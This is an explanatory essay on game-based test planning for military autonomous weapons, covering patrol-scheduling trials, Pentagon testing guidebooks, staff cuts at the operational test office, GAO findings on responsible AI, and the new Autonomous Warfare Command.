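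Fare dodgers are much easier to study than terrorists because there are so many of them. About 300,000 people a day rode the Los Angeles Metro, and one estimate put the annual loss from unpaid fares at 5.6 million dollars, or about five cents per rider per day. If better inspections recovered a fifth of the loss, the system would gain about 3,000 dollars a day. With an average fare of one dollar, that is 1 per cent of fare revenue, and a drop in ridership during a rainy week could hide it. A convincing trial would need to assign the new schedule to randomly chosen days or lines. The researchers had good reason to try the new schedule, since people are poor at making unpredictable schedules and find the work tiring.

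In 2020 Lily Xu and colleagues reported field trials in Uganda and Cambodia of PAWS, a program that predicts where poachers will strike and plans patrol routes. The trials supported its predictions of which areas were at high risk. They directly tested the program's description of the adversary, which was not possible with the airport systems. However, rangers might get much of the same benefit from an ordinary forecasting method.

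### Deterring an attacker and finding a flaw

Game-based patrol systems owe much of their advantage to being less predictable than a human scheduler, because a patrol can deter attackers who believe it might catch them, even if it catches nobody. That advantage mostly disappears when the goal is to find and repair flaws, since a test flight that finds nothing doesn't make the interceptor any better against an enemy, however unpredictably the flight was chosen.

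The benefits also last for different lengths of time. A deterred attacker may go to another airport or come back when the patrols stop. Repairing a flaw in the interceptor's software protects every depot that uses it, whether or not the enemy hears about the repair.

Testers can measure their success more easily than the police can, because they can plant flaws and count how many a plan finds, while the police can't arrange for real terrorists to attack on random days. The patrol record is therefore a weak substitute for an experiment that weapons testers could run.

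The Metro trial is relevant to contractors because a passenger deciding whether to buy a ticket, like a firm deciding whether to fit a cheaper part, weighs a small saving against the chance of an inspection. But passengers make that choice every day and can learn the odds from experience, whereas a contractor may face only a few inspections in the life of a programme.

### What American testers have instructions to do

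Two guidebooks from 2025 give the Pentagon's advice on developmental testing. Neither binds a weapons programme the way Directive 3000.09 does, with its clause on adaptive adversaries.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It is hard to generalise from one test to another because the components' outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can alter those outputs, and developers change the software quickly. The department's remedies include bringing testers in early, making sure requirements are testable, and adding formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a given property. None of the guidebook's headings mentions games or adversaries. The department promises that later editions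 will say more about reinforcement learning, which researchers use to train simulated opponents.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closer to the methods of game theory. It recommends adversarial testing, which generally means deliberately trying to make a system fail. It also has a section on automated outlier search, which looks for unusually bad results, and boundary testing, which looks for places where a small change in conditions changes what the system does. The guidebook covers designed experiments under the name "scientific test and analysis techniques". Its headings do not mention game theory or minimax.

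A tester who followed this advice could do much of what a game-based plan requires, since an automated search for the interceptor's worst results is close to finding the enemy's best response. But the search might list icing, a sensor fault and a decoy raid as outliers without showing which one to test in the next ten flights. The tester would still have to work out which of the bad results an enemy could and would cause, repair or restrict the weapon, and then search again as the enemy would.

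*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) lists adversarial testing among four lines of research that might solve the problems of testing such systems. It describes adversarial testing as especially important for defence because rare, catastrophic failures are harder to avoid there than in commercial use. In one of its examples, an enemy repeatedly triggers an unmanned aircraft's collision avoidance with illusions of nearby objects. An ordinary plan might test collision avoidance thoroughly and still treat each encounter as an accident.

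Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes a U.S. Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers operated a mixed formation of crewed and robotic vehicles for two weeks in a simulation, against a human-controlled opposing force. The formation adapted quickly, and the soldiers' reported workload stayed stable as missions grew more complex. The study had an opponent who could react, as a game-based plan does, but it did not include a search for tactics that the opposing team had missed.

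The working systems that An and Tambe describe schedule patrols and inspections, not weapons tests. Nagy's plan to have an algorithm write test scripts for weapons was still a proposal when he published it in 2022. Advocates of game-based test planning therefore have no record of better weapons to cite yet, and have to argue from patrols, simulations and other software.

### The test office after the 2025 cuts

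A game-based plan needs an independent reviewer who can question its assumptions about the enemy. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, is responsible for this in the largest American programmes, but it is much smaller than it was. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff and drop duplicated work and functions that the law doesn't require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he expected the changes to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster.

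GAO's report on the cuts, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), gives figures that add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense reports a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled, but the same fall to 30. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. On GAO's figures, programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly six, then fell to about four as the office regained some posts.

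These ratios understate the problem, because expertise matters as much as staff numbers. The office's staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Breaking Defense reports that the gaps in expertise include electronic warfare. In the four-planner example, it would have taken someone with that expertise to ask why the game's planner thought heavy jamming was impossible.

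Many new weapons may never come under the office's oversight. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received 10.6 million dollars in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of this route. It also reports that the office's oversight list in February 2026 included only 15 of about 110 active efforts. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the military services could use the route to avoid some operational tests.

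### The October findings and the new command

In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance on responsible AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and its January 2026 strategy put speed first. The report contains little directly about test plans, but it shows how much capacity there is for extra analysis. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division responsible for the guidance had filled three of its ten posts, 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete, and a council for sharing lessons did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter.

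GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and that officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after it entered service. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring in service, testers can't find out whether the enemy behaves as their model predicted.

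The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would unite the Pentagon's scattered drone work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memorandum of 30 November requires a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and sets initial operation for 1 October 2027. The officials in charge plan to consult Congress by the end of December about the command's powers to buy equipment, and wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no new law. National Law Review notes that a Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing.

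Such a command could run tests quickly and send the results directly to the units that use the weapons. But it would also be judging systems that it was created to field in large numbers. Gaier and Marshall's analysis of services that design their own tests applies here, because an outside office that sees only the final report can't tell which enemy tactics the command left out.

### Does faster fielding help or hurt?

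One argument for a game-based plan is that test flights are scarce. If a contractor releases new software every month and testers can fly only ten times per release, they can't repeat a 40-flight experiment each time. They can, however, run a search on a simulator over a weekend to help choose which ten raids to fly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing in repeated cycles, and that the Pentagon could adopt more of their practices. Automated opponents suit these cycles because testers can rerun old attacks on each release and search for new ones.

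The pace of drone warfare strengthens the argument for a game-based plan. In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, the military analyst Ryan quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that new drone technology can appear before the army has finished buying the previous generation. A tester who waits for a record of enemy tactics will therefore test against old ones. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon wants commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose their own mixes of systems because they face different conditions. A planner could treat the enemy in each theatre as a separate type and check whether a weapon that works against one would fail against the other.

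The opposing argument is that fast development leaves too little time and too few people for these methods. Suppose it takes 12 weeks to describe the enemy, build the simulator and check it against flights, while the software changes every six weeks. Every plan then applies to software that is two versions old. An office whose staff already work outside their expertise can't easily also check an enemy model. A poor model that nobody checks may be worse than none, because it concentrates the flights in the wrong places. The two officials in charge of the autonomous-warfare initiative have not said when operational testing will begin, so it isn't clear that there will be a test budget to divide.

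Incentives also work against game-based planning. A worst-case search mainly produces bad news about a weapon, and the Pentagon's leaders have made clear that they worry more about delay. In January 2026 Hegseth said that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Competitions and exercises already supply a live opponent, so an official in a hurry may reasonably ask why the department should pay for a simulated one too.

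The choice depends mainly on whether a programme already maintains a trustworthy simulator for other reasons. A contractor that trains its software by reinforcement learning probably does, so an overnight search for damaging raids would add little cost, provided that government testers can run the search themselves and check the worst results in flight. A programme without a simulator would struggle to build one before the next release. It would do better to use its flights on the combinatorial plan, which needs only a list of settings, and ask one experienced opponent to choose the last ten raids.
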